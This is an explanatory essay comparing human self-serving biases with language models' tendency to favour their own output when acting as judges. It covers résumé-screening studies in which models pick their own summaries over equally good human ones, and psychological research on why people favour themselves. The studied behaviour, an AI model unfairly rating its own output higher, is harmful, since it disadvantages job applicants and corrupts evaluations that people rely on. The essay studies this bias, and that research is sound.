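# Human self-serving biases as an analogy for AI self-preference

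## What is compared when AI self-preference is likened to human bias

People tend to favor themselves when they judge. They take credit for what goes well and overvalue what they have made, and most rate themselves above average. Language models now do a lot of judging too, and they often score their own writing higher than it deserves. Researchers have borrowed terms for this from psychology, including self-enhancement, narcissism and self-love. How well these terms fit depends on what causes the behavior in both people and models.

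Many job applicants now have a language model write or polish their résumés, and many employers have one read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, asked what happens when the same model does both. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each of nine models wrote its own version of the short summary at the top, using the rest of the résumé, and then had to pick the stronger summary, its own or the person's.

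The larger models chose their own summaries over human-written ones by a wide margin. After an adjustment for writing quality, the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human-written one ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest gap, choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100, or nearer 99 without the adjustment. The smallest model tested showed no such preference. Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with ten résumés competing for four interviews. Candidates who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries, and the differences were largest in sales and accounting.

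Adjusting for quality is hard because a model may write better summaries than most job seekers. Xu and colleagues used a regression to control for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These features only approximate quality, and a summary could be better in ways they don't capture, so the researchers also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three models in that check still chose their own summaries when the people thought the human version was better.

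A model that picks its own summary over a person's may prefer its own writing or machine writing in general, and this comparison can't distinguish the two. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own summaries, by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over LLaMA-3.3-70B's, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's summaries over its own by about 18 points. Relative to the human raters' judgments, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for itself. How strongly the models disfavored human writing also depended on the instructions. Telling the judge not to guess whether a person or an AI had written each summary cut LLaMA's gap from 79 points to 30, though GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61. Xu and colleagues designed that instruction to disrupt a model's recognition of its own text, but its wording concerns AI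 authorship in general.

Newer models show something fainter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score cover letters by eleven, with no human letters in the pool. When the judge also saw the candidate's CV, the strongest lean toward its own letters was 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 10, by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. Even the 0.22 probably overstates the matter, since the average judge also marked DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters up, by 0.10. Something like half of the model's good opinion of its own letters was an opinion that other judges shared. (Pagan and colleagues describe the earlier résumé result as models choosing themselves 67–82% of the time. That range is the gap, and the share is higher.)

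### Language models as judges

Turning a language model into a judge takes little more than a prompt. Model judges were needed to test chatbots, which answer open-ended questions that have no single right answer for a program to check. Human raters can assess these answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic methods. In pairwise comparison, the judge model is given a question and two answers, and names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, say, from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison picks up differences that scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems being tested.

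The method caught on because it worked fairly well. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The method also has faults unrelated to authorship. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. A judge this inconsistent will sometimes favor its own answer because of the order in which the answers appear, whoever wrote them.

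Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own output over that of other models or people, whether or not its own is better. It is legitimate when a strong model favors its own output because that output is better. It is harmful when the alternative is objectively better, as when a judge picks its own wrong solution to an arithmetic problem over a correct one. Résumé summaries have no answer key, so Xu and colleagues had to rely on regressions and raters instead.

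Shared belief, rather than favoritism, may explain even the arithmetic case. A judge that got the sum wrong may mark that answer correct no matter who wrote it, because it would give the same answer itself.

### Four human biases

Psychologists have named many ways people favor themselves, and four are relevant to the comparison with AI. Self-serving attribution means crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances or other people. For example, a student might credit a good grade to hard work and blame a bad one on an unfair exam. The better-than-average effect is most people's tendency to rate themselves above their group's average, as when nearly everyone in an office thinks they are one of its more considerate members.

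The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Someone with this bias might be sure that their brother got his politics from his friends, but that they got their own from the facts. The IKEA effect, named after the furniture chain whose customers assemble what they buy, is the tendency to value an object more because one built it. For example, someone who assembled a slightly crooked bookcase wants more for it than they would pay for the same bookcase from a neighbor's garage.

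A model that picks its own résumé summary looks most like the owner of the bookcase, since both are valuing something they made. But the owner remembers building the bookcase, while the screening model was given two texts to compare. If authorship affected its choice, it must somehow have detected that one of the texts was its own, an ability researchers call self-recognition.

The other three biases are less similar to AI self-preference. The better-than-average effect concerns what people think of themselves, so a closer match would be a model's estimate of its own skill or accuracy. Self-serving attribution requires a success or failure to explain, and the bias blind spot requires a question about one's own bias. A judge choosing between two summaries faces neither, so self-preference of the kind seen with résumés is not evidence that a model has the other three biases.

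### Where the words came from

Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology, citing a 1986 paper by Jonathon Brown on how people evaluate themselves and others. In their data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to determine whether the models had the bias.

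Researchers kept using the name without the caveat, and some introduced stronger terms. Koo and colleagues used "egocentric bias" in 2023, according to *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalog of judge-model biases. In November 2023, Liu, Moosavi and Lin made the comparison to narcissism in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, which also has "ego" in its subtitle. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" as one of the stock problems of automatic evaluation.

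Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) went furthest in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They use "self-love", which they trace with some caution to Aristotle, for the whole range of self-enhancing effects, and keep "self-preference" for particular experimental results. Soon afterwards, *neuralFOMO* (2025) applied "narcissism" to models that persistently rate themselves above a peer when asked to compare. Liu and colleagues had meant giving high scores to a piece of text, so two papers that both report narcissism in language models may have measured quite different things.

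Other researchers have moved away from psychological terms. *Play Favorites* (2025) also uses the plainer "self-bias" for a judge that systematically gives higher scores to its own outputs. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues questioned the label "narcissist" and found that only 51% of earlier examples stayed statistically significant once they accounted for the judge's own quality.

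### Same behavior, same process, same motive

Two biases can be alike in their behavior, their causal process, or their function or motive. Behavior is whatever an observer can count, such as how often the judge picks itself or how far its scores exceed other people's. The causal process is the steps that lead to the verdict. The function or motive is what the bias does for whoever has it, such as protecting their self-esteem.

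The judges that Liu and colleagues tested show how far apart these can come, because their workings are out in the open. They are older systems such as BARTScore, built on a language model called BART, and they don't answer a question about quality at all. Each one computes how probable its underlying model finds a text:

score = Σₜ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₍<t₎, S)

Here hₜ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position t, h₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and S is an accompanying text, such as the article that a summary condenses. The weight wₜ is normally the same for every token. The score is high when the text has low perplexity, which means that the model assigns high probability to its tokens. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so it tends to give its own text a high score.

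Liu and colleagues tested 20 evaluators on summaries of news articles, with each score calculated as a sum of logarithms. The evaluators tended to give higher scores to text from their own underlying model, most clearly when they had no human-written summary to compare against. This resembles a judge overrating their own work, but the calculation has no term for who wrote the text, and nothing in it could want to look good.

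Evaluators also sometimes preferred summaries from a different model family. Those built on the language model T5 and trained further on one news dataset favored summaries by BART models trained on that dataset over summaries by plain T5 models. This is roughly what one would expect if the preference came from familiarity, but it would be odd if it came from self-regard.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* extends the same explanation to current judges, claiming that they in effect equate quality with likelihood. This is a stronger claim than the one about BARTScore, because a current judge writes a verdict in response to a prompt, and it takes an experiment to establish whether the text's probability drives that verdict.

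People can also favor their own work because of its style rather than because it is theirs. Lehr and colleagues give the example of a writer who emulates an admired author. Such a writer will think well of their own pages because they love the style, so a stranger's pages in that style should please them just as much. Nobody could distinguish this writer from a vain one just by looking at how they rate their own work. That would require varying either the author or the style while keeping the other the same.

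Sharing a process doesn't guarantee a shared motive either. People also tend to like what is familiar. If a novelist preferred her own sentences only for that reason, her preference and BARTScore's would have partly similar causes, but neither would come from a wish to think well of oneself.

### The disputes on each side

Psychologists disagree about why people favor themselves, which makes it harder to say how closely models resemble people. On the motivational account, people do it because they want to think well of themselves. A student who fails an exam blames the exam because blaming herself would hurt. On the informational account, self-favoring follows from what people know, expect and attend to, without any such wish. The student studied and expected to pass, so a pass needs no special explanation, but a failure leads her to look for an unusual cause, and the exam is the obvious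 candidate.

The dispute about models is similar. Lehr and colleagues argue, from 72 experiments, that models associate their own identity with good, and that they prefer whichever identity their instructions assign them. The researchers use "self-identification" to mean a model's representation of which model it is. They had reasons to expect the opposite. Human self-love is thought to have evolved because it helped people survive, and models have faced no comparable selection. Models also have no childhood in which an identity forms, and their training to be nice should, if anything, reduce self-praise.

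The rival view attributes most of the behavior to evaluation errors, familiar text and shared beliefs. Roytburg and colleagues point out that when a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the reason may be that it judges such questions poorly, whoever wrote the answer. Both views could be correct for different behaviors, since associating a model's name with praise is very different from choosing between two unlabeled summaries.

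How closely a judge model without motives could resemble people depends on which account of human bias is correct. If the informational account is right, such a model could closely resemble people in both process and behavior. If the motivational account is right, the model resembles them only in behavior, and showing a deeper similarity would require evidence of something inside the model that functions like a wish. Calling a model narcissistic assumes the motivational account of people and extends it to the model.

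## The view that people favor themselves because they want to think well of themselves

On the motivational account, people lean toward conclusions that let them keep a good opinion of themselves, because having one is pleasant and losing it hurts. In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection*, Alicke and Sedikides (2009) divide this motive in two. Self-enhancement leads people to think a little better of themselves and operates in the background most of the time. Self-protection starts when something threatens a view of themselves that they care about, and it can lead them to distort the facts much more.

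People can have either motive without knowing it. For instance, people shown pairs of letters tend to prefer the letter that appears in their own name, without realizing that this is why. The account also doesn't require deep self-deception. Alicke and Sedikides suspect that people half know that many of their excuses are excuses. A student who blames everything but his own study habits for a bad grade may drop the story as soon as someone shows doubt.

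Alicke and Sedikides limit their claim to one motive, the wish to raise one's opinion of oneself or to stop it from falling. They accept that a judgment can flatter someone without that wish having produced it. For example, two people who work on a project together each remember their own contributions best, so each may claim more than half the credit without being vain. The motivational account therefore needs evidence that the wish helped produce the judgment.

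### From a bad grade to a good excuse

Suppose a student who thinks she is good at mathematics fails an exam. Alicke and Sedikides's scheme distinguishes four levels: the one she aspires to, the one she believes she has reached, the one she has actually reached, and the lowest one she can comfortably believe she is at. The failure pushes her belief about herself toward that lowest level. She can respond by studying harder to raise her actual level, or by reinterpreting the result. Alicke and Sedikides expect people to reinterpret when action has failed, looks unlikely to work or takes too much effort.

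In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people's wishes affect their reasoning by changing which beliefs and mental strategies they use. People who want to be accurate use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the ones most likely to produce it. For example, a student who did badly on an exam and wants to think well of herself searches her memory for problems with the exam. She remembers a badly worded question and a noisy room, but doesn't think of the weekend when she meant to study and didn't.

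She also applies different standards to what she finds. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reviews earlier evidence that people readily accept information that suggests something pleasant and pick apart information that suggests the opposite. The student believes a classmate who calls the exam unfair, but if the instructor mentions that most of the class passed, she wonders how many of them had seen last year's questions.

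Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. The student can't persuade herself that she passed. Alicke and Sedikides give the example of a tennis player who hasn't won a single game and can't plausibly attribute this to the opponent having a lucky day. They expect most people's self-views to end up slightly or moderately more favorable than the truth. The more bad news people get, the bigger their excuses have to be, so a poet whom nearly every magazine has rejected may end up dismissing modern poetry as a whole.

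The effect of the wish is hard to isolate because wishing and thinking work together here. Selective search and uneven standards could have other causes. For example, the noisy room may be easier to remember than the missed weekend. To show that a wish affects the search, an experimenter has to strengthen or weaken the wish without changing the person's relevant information.

### How large the biases are

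*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of how people explain good and bad events. People more readily attributed good events than bad ones to causes that were internal, lasting and wide-ranging, such as their own intelligence. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), which is large by psychologists' usual standards. The bias appeared in nearly all populations, though it was weaker in Asian samples and in people with depression.

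The result for depression fits the motivational account if depressed people protect their self-esteem less than other people do. But people with depression also tend to expect things to go badly. Miller and Ross argued in 1975 that people take credit for the outcomes they expected, and someone who expects to fail has little reason to treat a failure as a fluke.

The better-than-average effect is also large. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, collected 291 samples from 124 published articles, with more than 950,000 participants in total, all but about 45,000 of whom came from five very large samples. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer. The effect was 0.91 when people compared themselves directly with the average person, but 0.62 when they gave their percentile. The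 percentile method is the cleanest, because only half of a group can rank above its median, whereas most of a group can be above its average if a few members are far below it.

Journals may be more likely to publish striking results, which would inflate these figures. One standard correction for this lowered the overall estimate only from 0.78 to 0.72, and the estimate was still 0.50 under the harshest assumption that Zell and colleagues tried. The effect for abilities is less secure. It was 0.51, compared with 0.89 for personality traits, and it fell to 0.09 under the harshest assumption.

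Some of these results are hard to explain with the motivational account. In seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, people put themselves well above average on the easy ones (1.10) and below average on the hard ones (−0.52). People who want to think well of themselves should want to be good at hard things too. Perhaps few people can plausibly claim to be good at something hard like juggling, but that would explain only why they don't rate themselves above average, not why they rate themselves below it.

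Alicke and Sedikides, two of the account's main defenders, wrote in 2009 that people favor themselves more on negative traits than on positive ones, and thought this fit with self-protection being the stronger motive. Ten years later, Zell and colleagues, including both Alicke and Sedikides, found the opposite in 36 samples that rated both kinds of trait. The effect was 0.92 for positive traits and 0.62 for negative ones, and they suggested that self-enhancement may be the stronger motive. If the motivational account can explain either result, neither tests it well.

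### Whether people everywhere have the motive

If everyone needs to think well of themselves, the biases should appear in every culture. Heine and Hamamura (2007) combined 91 comparisons between Westerners and East Asians and concluded that they do not. Westerners favored themselves by 0.87 standard deviations and Asian Americans by 0.52, while East Asians did not favor themselves (−0.01). The gap between Westerners and East Asians appeared with every method except tests of implicit self-esteem, which try to measure how people feel about themselves without asking them.

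Alicke and Sedikides address that exception by arguing that East Asians love themselves as much as Westerners do but boast less openly, and that they favor themselves on the qualities their cultures value. In 11 sets of samples that Zell and colleagues could compare directly, the better-than-average effect was 0.98 for European Americans (their label for Western samples generally) and 0.40 for East Asians. Three of the studies separated individualistic traits, such as being independent, from collectivistic ones, such as being loyal. The effect on individualistic traits was 1.20 for European Americans and 0.41 for East Asians, but the gap disappeared on collectivistic traits, where the East Asian figure was 1.03.

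This result supports the idea of a universal motive that applies to whatever a culture values. But three studies are few, and Zell and colleagues ask for more before anyone draws strong conclusions. The pattern could also arise without such a motive. People who grow up somewhere that prizes loyalty probably get more practice at being loyal and hear more praise for it, so they can recall more examples when they rate their own loyalty on a questionnaire.

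### Threats to self-esteem

Psychologists can't tell from averages why people favor themselves, so they look at what makes the bias larger or smaller. If people do it to feel good about themselves, the bias should grow when something threatens their self-esteem and shrink after something else restores it. It should be larger for traits they care about. It should also shrink when the evidence is clear or when people must answer for their judgments, because a flattering conclusion is then harder to justify. But each of these patterns is evidence of the motive only to the extent that people without the motive wouldn't show it too.

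Researchers have paid the most attention to threats to people's view of themselves. In *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, Campbell and Sedikides (1999) reviewed experiments on self-serving attribution and identified 14 factors that seemed to change the size of the bias. These included how important the task was, whether people had chosen it, how high their self-esteem was and whether they expected to do well. For each factor, they worked out which condition should threaten people more, and they found that the bias was larger in that condition.

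However, many of these factors change what people know or expect as well as how threatened they feel. Failure hurts more when people expected to succeed, but it also surprises them more, so even someone with no self-esteem to protect might look for an unusual cause. The same applies to important tasks, because people tend to prepare for them and so have better reason to expect success.

Dunning and colleagues avoided this problem by threatening people's self-image in one area and measuring the bias in another. They gave 24 Cornell students a word test and told them that graduate schools would soon use tests like it to select applicants. For each item, students saw three words, such as "elephant," "lapse" and "vivid," and had to name a fourth that goes with all of them (here, "memory"). Thirteen students took a hard version and heard that they had scored in the bottom 30% nationally. The other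 11 took an easy version and heard that they were in the top 15%.

During a break, the students did what they thought was a favor for a graduate student. They read about someone whose marriage had lasted 25 years and rated how much each of that person's attributes, such as being the youngest child or having had a mother with a job, had helped the marriage last. Students who had just failed gave more credit to the attributes they shared with the person than to the ones they didn't, by 0.67 on a standardized scale. For students who had succeeded, the difference was 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

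Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, 32 students read about a successful therapist. Those who expected to play a therapist in front of others thought their own attributes mattered more for a therapist's success (by 0.47), while those who expected only to watch did not (−0.14). In the other, 20 students rated strangers after passing or failing the word test. After failing, they gave strangers who resembled them an average of 5.2 out of 7 and strangers who didn't 4.1. After passing, the averages were 4.5 and 4.6. These students had described their own personalities a week or two earlier, so they couldn't have adjusted their self-descriptions to match.

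Failing the test seems to have taught the students nothing that would change their opinion of marriage. A bad score on a word test has no bearing on whether youngest children make good spouses, and the experimenters decided at random who would fail. Someone who wanted to explain the result without motives would have to argue, for example, that failure turns people's attention to themselves, so their own attributes come to mind first. That is possible, but the motivational explanation fits the result more naturally.

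The evidence is thin, however. Dunning and colleagues report that in each experiment they tested what they expected to be a first wave of students, then stopped because the effects were already significant. Checking early with the option of continuing raises the chance of a false positive, though they present stopping early as a sign of how strong the effects are. Two of the three key results were barely significant. The test statistic was 4.37 in the marriage experiment, where significance required about 4.35, and 4.42 in the experiment with strangers, where it required about 4.41. There was also no neutral group, so the failures may have increased the bias or the successes may have reduced it.

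In a 2012 experiment by Jonathon Brown, which Zell and colleagues describe, people who received bad news about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than a neutral group that received no news. Someone who simply updated on the evidence would, if anything, think less of himself after bad news.

### Vague traits and important traits

People can flatter themselves more easily when a trait's meaning is unclear. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found in 1989 that people overrate themselves on traits that could describe many kinds of behavior. Dunning and colleagues say that people show no discernible bias on traits such as punctuality, where everyone knows what counts. This fits Kunda's limit well, since a flattering answer is easier to justify when the trait is vague.

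But vague standards would produce the same result even if people had no wish to think well of themselves. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a father who thought good driving meant caution and a grandson who thinks it means quick reactions. Each would consider himself the better driver, and each could be right by his own definition. Clear definitions bring such ratings closer together whether or not anyone was vain. Dunning and colleagues make a similar point about drivers from Boston and drivers from the country, who learn to handle different roads and form different ideas of skill. A language model asked to pick the "stronger" of two résumé summaries is in much the same position if nobody defines strength, because the training that shaped its idea of good writing also shaped how it writes.

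Vagueness can't explain why people's definitions become more flattering when they have something at stake. The therapist and marriage experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the motivational account than the finding about vague traits, even though the experiments are small.

Zell and colleagues cite studies in which the better-than-average effect was larger for traits that people considered important. This pattern is weaker evidence that people flatter themselves than it seems, because people also work at what they care about and notice how they are doing. Their high ratings may be partly accurate, or they may have more successes to remember.

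Kunda's 1987 study had this problem. Kunda asked students why someone had done well at professional school, and only those who hoped to attend one themselves gave more credit to attributes they shared with that person. Dunning and colleagues, who were sympathetic to Kunda's view, listed several explanations for this result that involve no motive. The students with plans may have been better students, and so reasonable models of success. They may have made those plans because they already resembled people who succeed. Or they may just have thought about the subject more. The therapist experiment was meant to fix this by using chance to decide who would care.

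### Reassurance

Self-affirmation means reminding oneself of something one values, such as being a good friend, often before facing a threat in another part of life. If it reduced self-serving bias, that would be strong evidence that the bias has a motive. A student who writes about her friendships after failing mathematics learns nothing about why she failed, so if her explanation depended only on information and expectations, there would be no obvious reason for it to change. But if she makes excuses in order to think well of herself, she would need them less after writing about her friendships.

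Dunning and colleagues thought their successful students might have had such an experience, which left them with less need to prove themselves. They had expected some self-favoring even without a threat, because earlier studies had often found it, but unthreatened students showed none in any of the three experiments. They compare the effect of success with Claude Steele's finding that people who affirm their central values feel less need to reduce dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. But the students who only expected to watch the therapy session hadn't succeeded at anything, and they showed no bias either. Steele's finding is also about dissonance, so it supports the prediction about self-serving judgments only by analogy.

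### Clear evidence and accountability

Alicke and Sedikides expect the wish for accuracy to outweigh the wish to think well of oneself when mistakes would have serious consequences. They also expect people to claim less when the facts are plain, as the tennis player would. This second expectation hardly distinguishes the two accounts, because people should also correct an honest mistake when the evidence is clear. Similarly, a judge model may mark its own wrong sum correct because it would give that answer again. If it changed its verdict after seeing the answer key, that wouldn't show that it had been flattering itself.

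Experiments with high stakes should be more informative, because people can presumably set aside a convenient belief when it starts to cost them money, but can't correct an honest mistake just because they are paid to be accurate. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outrank others on objective tests, and in which payments for unbiased self-assessment did not eliminate the bias. These results show that people believe what they say about themselves and aren't just trying to impress the experimenter. They also count slightly against the motivational account, or at least against the version in which people are partly aware that they are flattering themselves. Defenders of the account can answer that a sincere belief may still come from a wish to think well of oneself, but then their account fits the evidence whether or not money changes the bias.

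Stronger evidence comes from cases where people treat the same information differently depending on whom it concerns. Zell and Alicke had students take parts of a social sensitivity test every two weeks for ten weeks. The students learned whether their scores were rising or falling and whether they generally did better or worse than a large group of other students. Observers received the same information about them. The observers ignored the trend and relied on the comparison with other students. The test-takers used the trend only when it was rising, so they rated themselves more highly than the observers did, regardless of whether they had done better or worse than others. The test-takers did know things that the observers didn't, such as how hard they had tried, but that gave them no obvious reason to consider a trend only when it was good.

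In 2001, Alicke and others had people rate themselves on a trait, then later gave each person that same rating as the average person's. People still rated themselves above average. They weren't misjudging the average person, since the experimenters had told them the average.

Alicke's own explanation involves a rule of thumb, "I am better than average," which people apply without much thought. Zell and colleagues found some support for it. The better-than-average effect was larger in studies that had people rate themselves on many traits, where they are more likely to fall back on such a rule, and it persists when people do another mental task at the same time. Zell and colleagues suggest that the rule rests on a need to see oneself as a good and capable person. Even if it began that way, the rule could later produce the bias when people have no wish to think well of themselves, and a language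 model might learn a similar rule from human writing without ever having had the need.

### A wish for confirmation

If a motive leads people to favor themselves, it may be the wish to have their beliefs about themselves confirmed. William Swann's self-verification theory proposes that people want this confirmation whether or not the beliefs are flattering. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so wanting confirmation and wanting praise usually lead to the same behavior. Zell and colleagues concede that Swann's theory could explain several pieces of their best evidence. People are surer of themselves on traits that matter to them, and they look harder for confirmation of what they are sure of. Bad news about their intelligence contradicts what they believe, so they look for reasons to believe it again.

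People with higher self-esteem also rate themselves further above average. The correlation was 0.34 across 14 studies, and it fits either motive. The two motives predict different reactions in people who think poorly of themselves. If such people want to feel better, failure should lead them to define success in flattering ways, as it did the Cornell students. If they want confirmation, they should feel threatened by success instead and respond by defining competence in ways that exclude them. There is some reason to expect the second result, since people with low self-regard tend to prefer partners who also think little of them. Dunning and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it.

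## The view that information and expectations explain human self-favoring

The informational account explains self-favoring without appealing to any wish, even a wish to have one's beliefs confirmed. If it is right, someone with no stake in the matter should reach much the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Dale Miller and Michael Ross made the best-known case for this view in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975). They pointed out that people usually intend and expect to succeed. If a cook's cake rises as he intended, he can reasonably think he caused it. If it collapses, he may blame the oven because the result isn't what he expected from his own efforts.

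Miller and Ross also thought that success often gives people better evidence of their own influence. Suppose a teacher keeps trying new ways to explain fractions to a struggling pupil. If the pupil's marks rise as the methods change, the teacher has some reason to take credit. If the marks stay low whatever the teacher tries, the methods don't seem to matter, so the trouble seems to lie with the pupil. Both conclusions follow from whether the marks changed when the teaching did, though an onlooker might think the teacher was claiming credit and shifting blame.

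A similar argument applies to the bias blind spot. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that this bias may serve self-enhancement, but they also trace it to the fact that other people sometimes see things differently. People tend to feel that they see an issue as it is. If a friend looks at the same facts and disagrees, the natural explanation is that something has distorted the friend's judgment.

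### Knowing more about oneself than about others

The better-than-average effect needs a different explanation, because people can expect to do well without expecting to do better than others. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, start from the fact that people usually know more about themselves than about others. If a student knew every answer on a test, her score suggests that the test was easy and that other students probably did well too, but they are unlikely to have all gotten everything right. Her best guess for their scores is therefore a little lower than her own, and she concludes that she is above average. By the same reasoning, a student who knew none of the answers should guess that others did a little better and conclude that he is below average.

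This view explains why people rate themselves below average at hard things like juggling, which is difficult to explain with the motivational account. Moore and Small tested the idea by giving 255 people, mostly students, a ten-question trivia quiz. The easy version asked, for example, which country has Berlin as its capital, and the hard one asked for the capital of Azerbaijan. Before the quiz, participants expected to do about as well as others. After the hard quiz, they guessed that they had gotten 2.62 questions right and others 3.54. After the easy quiz, they guessed 8.26 for themselves and 8.05 for others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Averaged over both quizzes, people thought they had done worse than others, which would be surprising if they mainly wanted to think well of themselves.

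The argument also applies to traits such as honesty. Most people tell the truth most of the time, but each person can be sure of this only about themselves. They will tend to underestimate how honest others are, so most will think they are unusually honest. Moore and Small cite a 1989 study by Paunonen in which people favored themselves more on common good traits that are hard to observe in others. The difference was larger when people compared themselves with strangers than with close friends.

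In a second experiment, Moore and Small controlled what people knew. They had 251 students guess the weights of ten people from photographs, a task on which it is hard to tell how well one has done. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds (the easy version) or within 4 pounds (the hard one). Some students then learned their own score, some learned the average score of earlier participants, and the rest learned nothing. Moore and Small measured how far students placed themselves above average on the easy version or below average on the hard one. The result was 0.40 points for students who learned nothing, 1.27 for those who learned their own score, and −0.29 for those who learned the average score, a reversal of the usual pattern.

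Perhaps the best evidence that this pattern doesn't require self-regard comes from an experiment in which people judged strangers instead of themselves. Moore and Small showed 113 volunteers the answers of one of two strangers who had taken the same trivia quiz, then asked them to compare the two. When volunteers had seen the answers of the stranger they were asked about, they expected that stranger to beat the other by 0.66 points on the easy quiz and to lose by 0.25 on the hard one. The pattern reversed when they had seen the other stranger's answers instead.

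People may also answer a simpler question than the one a researcher asks. Klar and Giladi found that when people said how much happier they were than others, their answers depended heavily on how happy they were and hardly at all on how happy they thought others were. Moore and Small warn that such results need not reflect a mistake. If everyone in a class knew their own height and the class average, they could compare themselves with the class accurately, and their answers would still differ only because their own heights differed. Still, people in the trivia experiment neglected others somewhat, particularly when they rated themselves on a vague seven-point scale instead of estimating a difference in points.

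### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that "overconfidence" can refer to. Overestimation means thinking one did better than one did, as when a student gets three questions right and thinks she got five. Overplacement means thinking one did better relative to others than one did, as when a student thinks he came first but half the class beat him. Overprecision means being too sure of one's beliefs. If someone is 90% sure of each range she gives for the lengths of various rivers, but only half the ranges contain the true length, her ranges are too narrow.

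Moore and Healy put the argument about unequal information into a formula. They treat a person's score as the sum of how easy the quiz was for everyone and how much better or worse than others that person did. Someone who learns her own score has to work out how much of it came from each. If she follows Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, then:

expected score of others = β · m + (1 − β) · x, where β = v_L / (v_S + v_L)

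Here x is her own score and m is the average she expected before the quiz. The variance v_S measures her uncertainty about how easy the quiz would be, and v_L measures how much people's scores vary on the same quiz. Since β lies between 0 and 1, her guess for others falls between the average she expected and her own score. Suppose she expected an average of 5 and the two variances are equal. If she scores 9, she will guess that others averaged 7, and if she scores 1, she will guess 3.

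Before she learns her score, she has only an impression of how she did, so she should also pull her guess about herself toward 5, though not as far as her guess about others. If everyone scored 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 6.5 for others, underestimating her own score but still overplacing herself. On a hard quiz where everyone scored 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3.5 for others, overestimating her own score and underplacing herself.

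Moore and Healy found this pattern when 82 people each took 18 ten-question quizzes and were paid partly for accurate predictions. The table gives the average errors in the estimates people made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers. The overplacement figures account for how much better or worse than others people actually did.

| Quiz | Average score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
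|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

A wish to look good does not easily explain why people would overestimate their scores on hard quizzes while underestimating how they ranked against others on the same quizzes. Participants also showed no general belief in their own superiority. Before the quizzes, they predicted an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for a random earlier participant. Their errors didn't steadily shrink over the 18 rounds, which makes sense if they were already using their information fairly well.

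Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain overprecision, which is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. Their participants' 90% confidence ranges contained the right score only 73% of the time. This was true on easy and hard quizzes, and for other people's scores as well as their own. So people can be too sure of their estimates without flattering themselves.

### When most drivers can rationally rank themselves highly

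Moore and Healy's quiz-takers misjudge how well they did because quizzes turn out easier or harder than they expected. Benoît and Dubra's *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) showed that most people can rate themselves above average even if nothing surprises them and they reason perfectly.

They imagine three equally common types of driver. In a given period, a low-skilled driver has a 47/80 chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 9/16 chance, and a high-skilled driver has a 1/20 chance. Everyone knows these numbers, but nobody knows their own type. The average of the three chances is 40%, so after one period 60% of drivers have caused no accident. By Bayes's rule, the chance that one of these drivers is highly skilled is:

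(1/3 × 19/20) ÷ 3/5 = 19/36 ≈ 53%

In a survey, 60% of drivers could therefore correctly say that they were probably in the top third. The drivers who had an accident would put their chance of being in the top third at 1/24, or about 4%. Across the whole population, all drivers' estimates would average exactly one third, as they should.

Most drivers have a clean record, which is some evidence of skill, so most can rationally conclude that they are better than average. Most people have failed at hard skills, such as riding a unicycle, so most can rationally conclude that they are worse than average at them. Benoît and Dubra conclude that these self-ratings alone can't show that people are overconfident.

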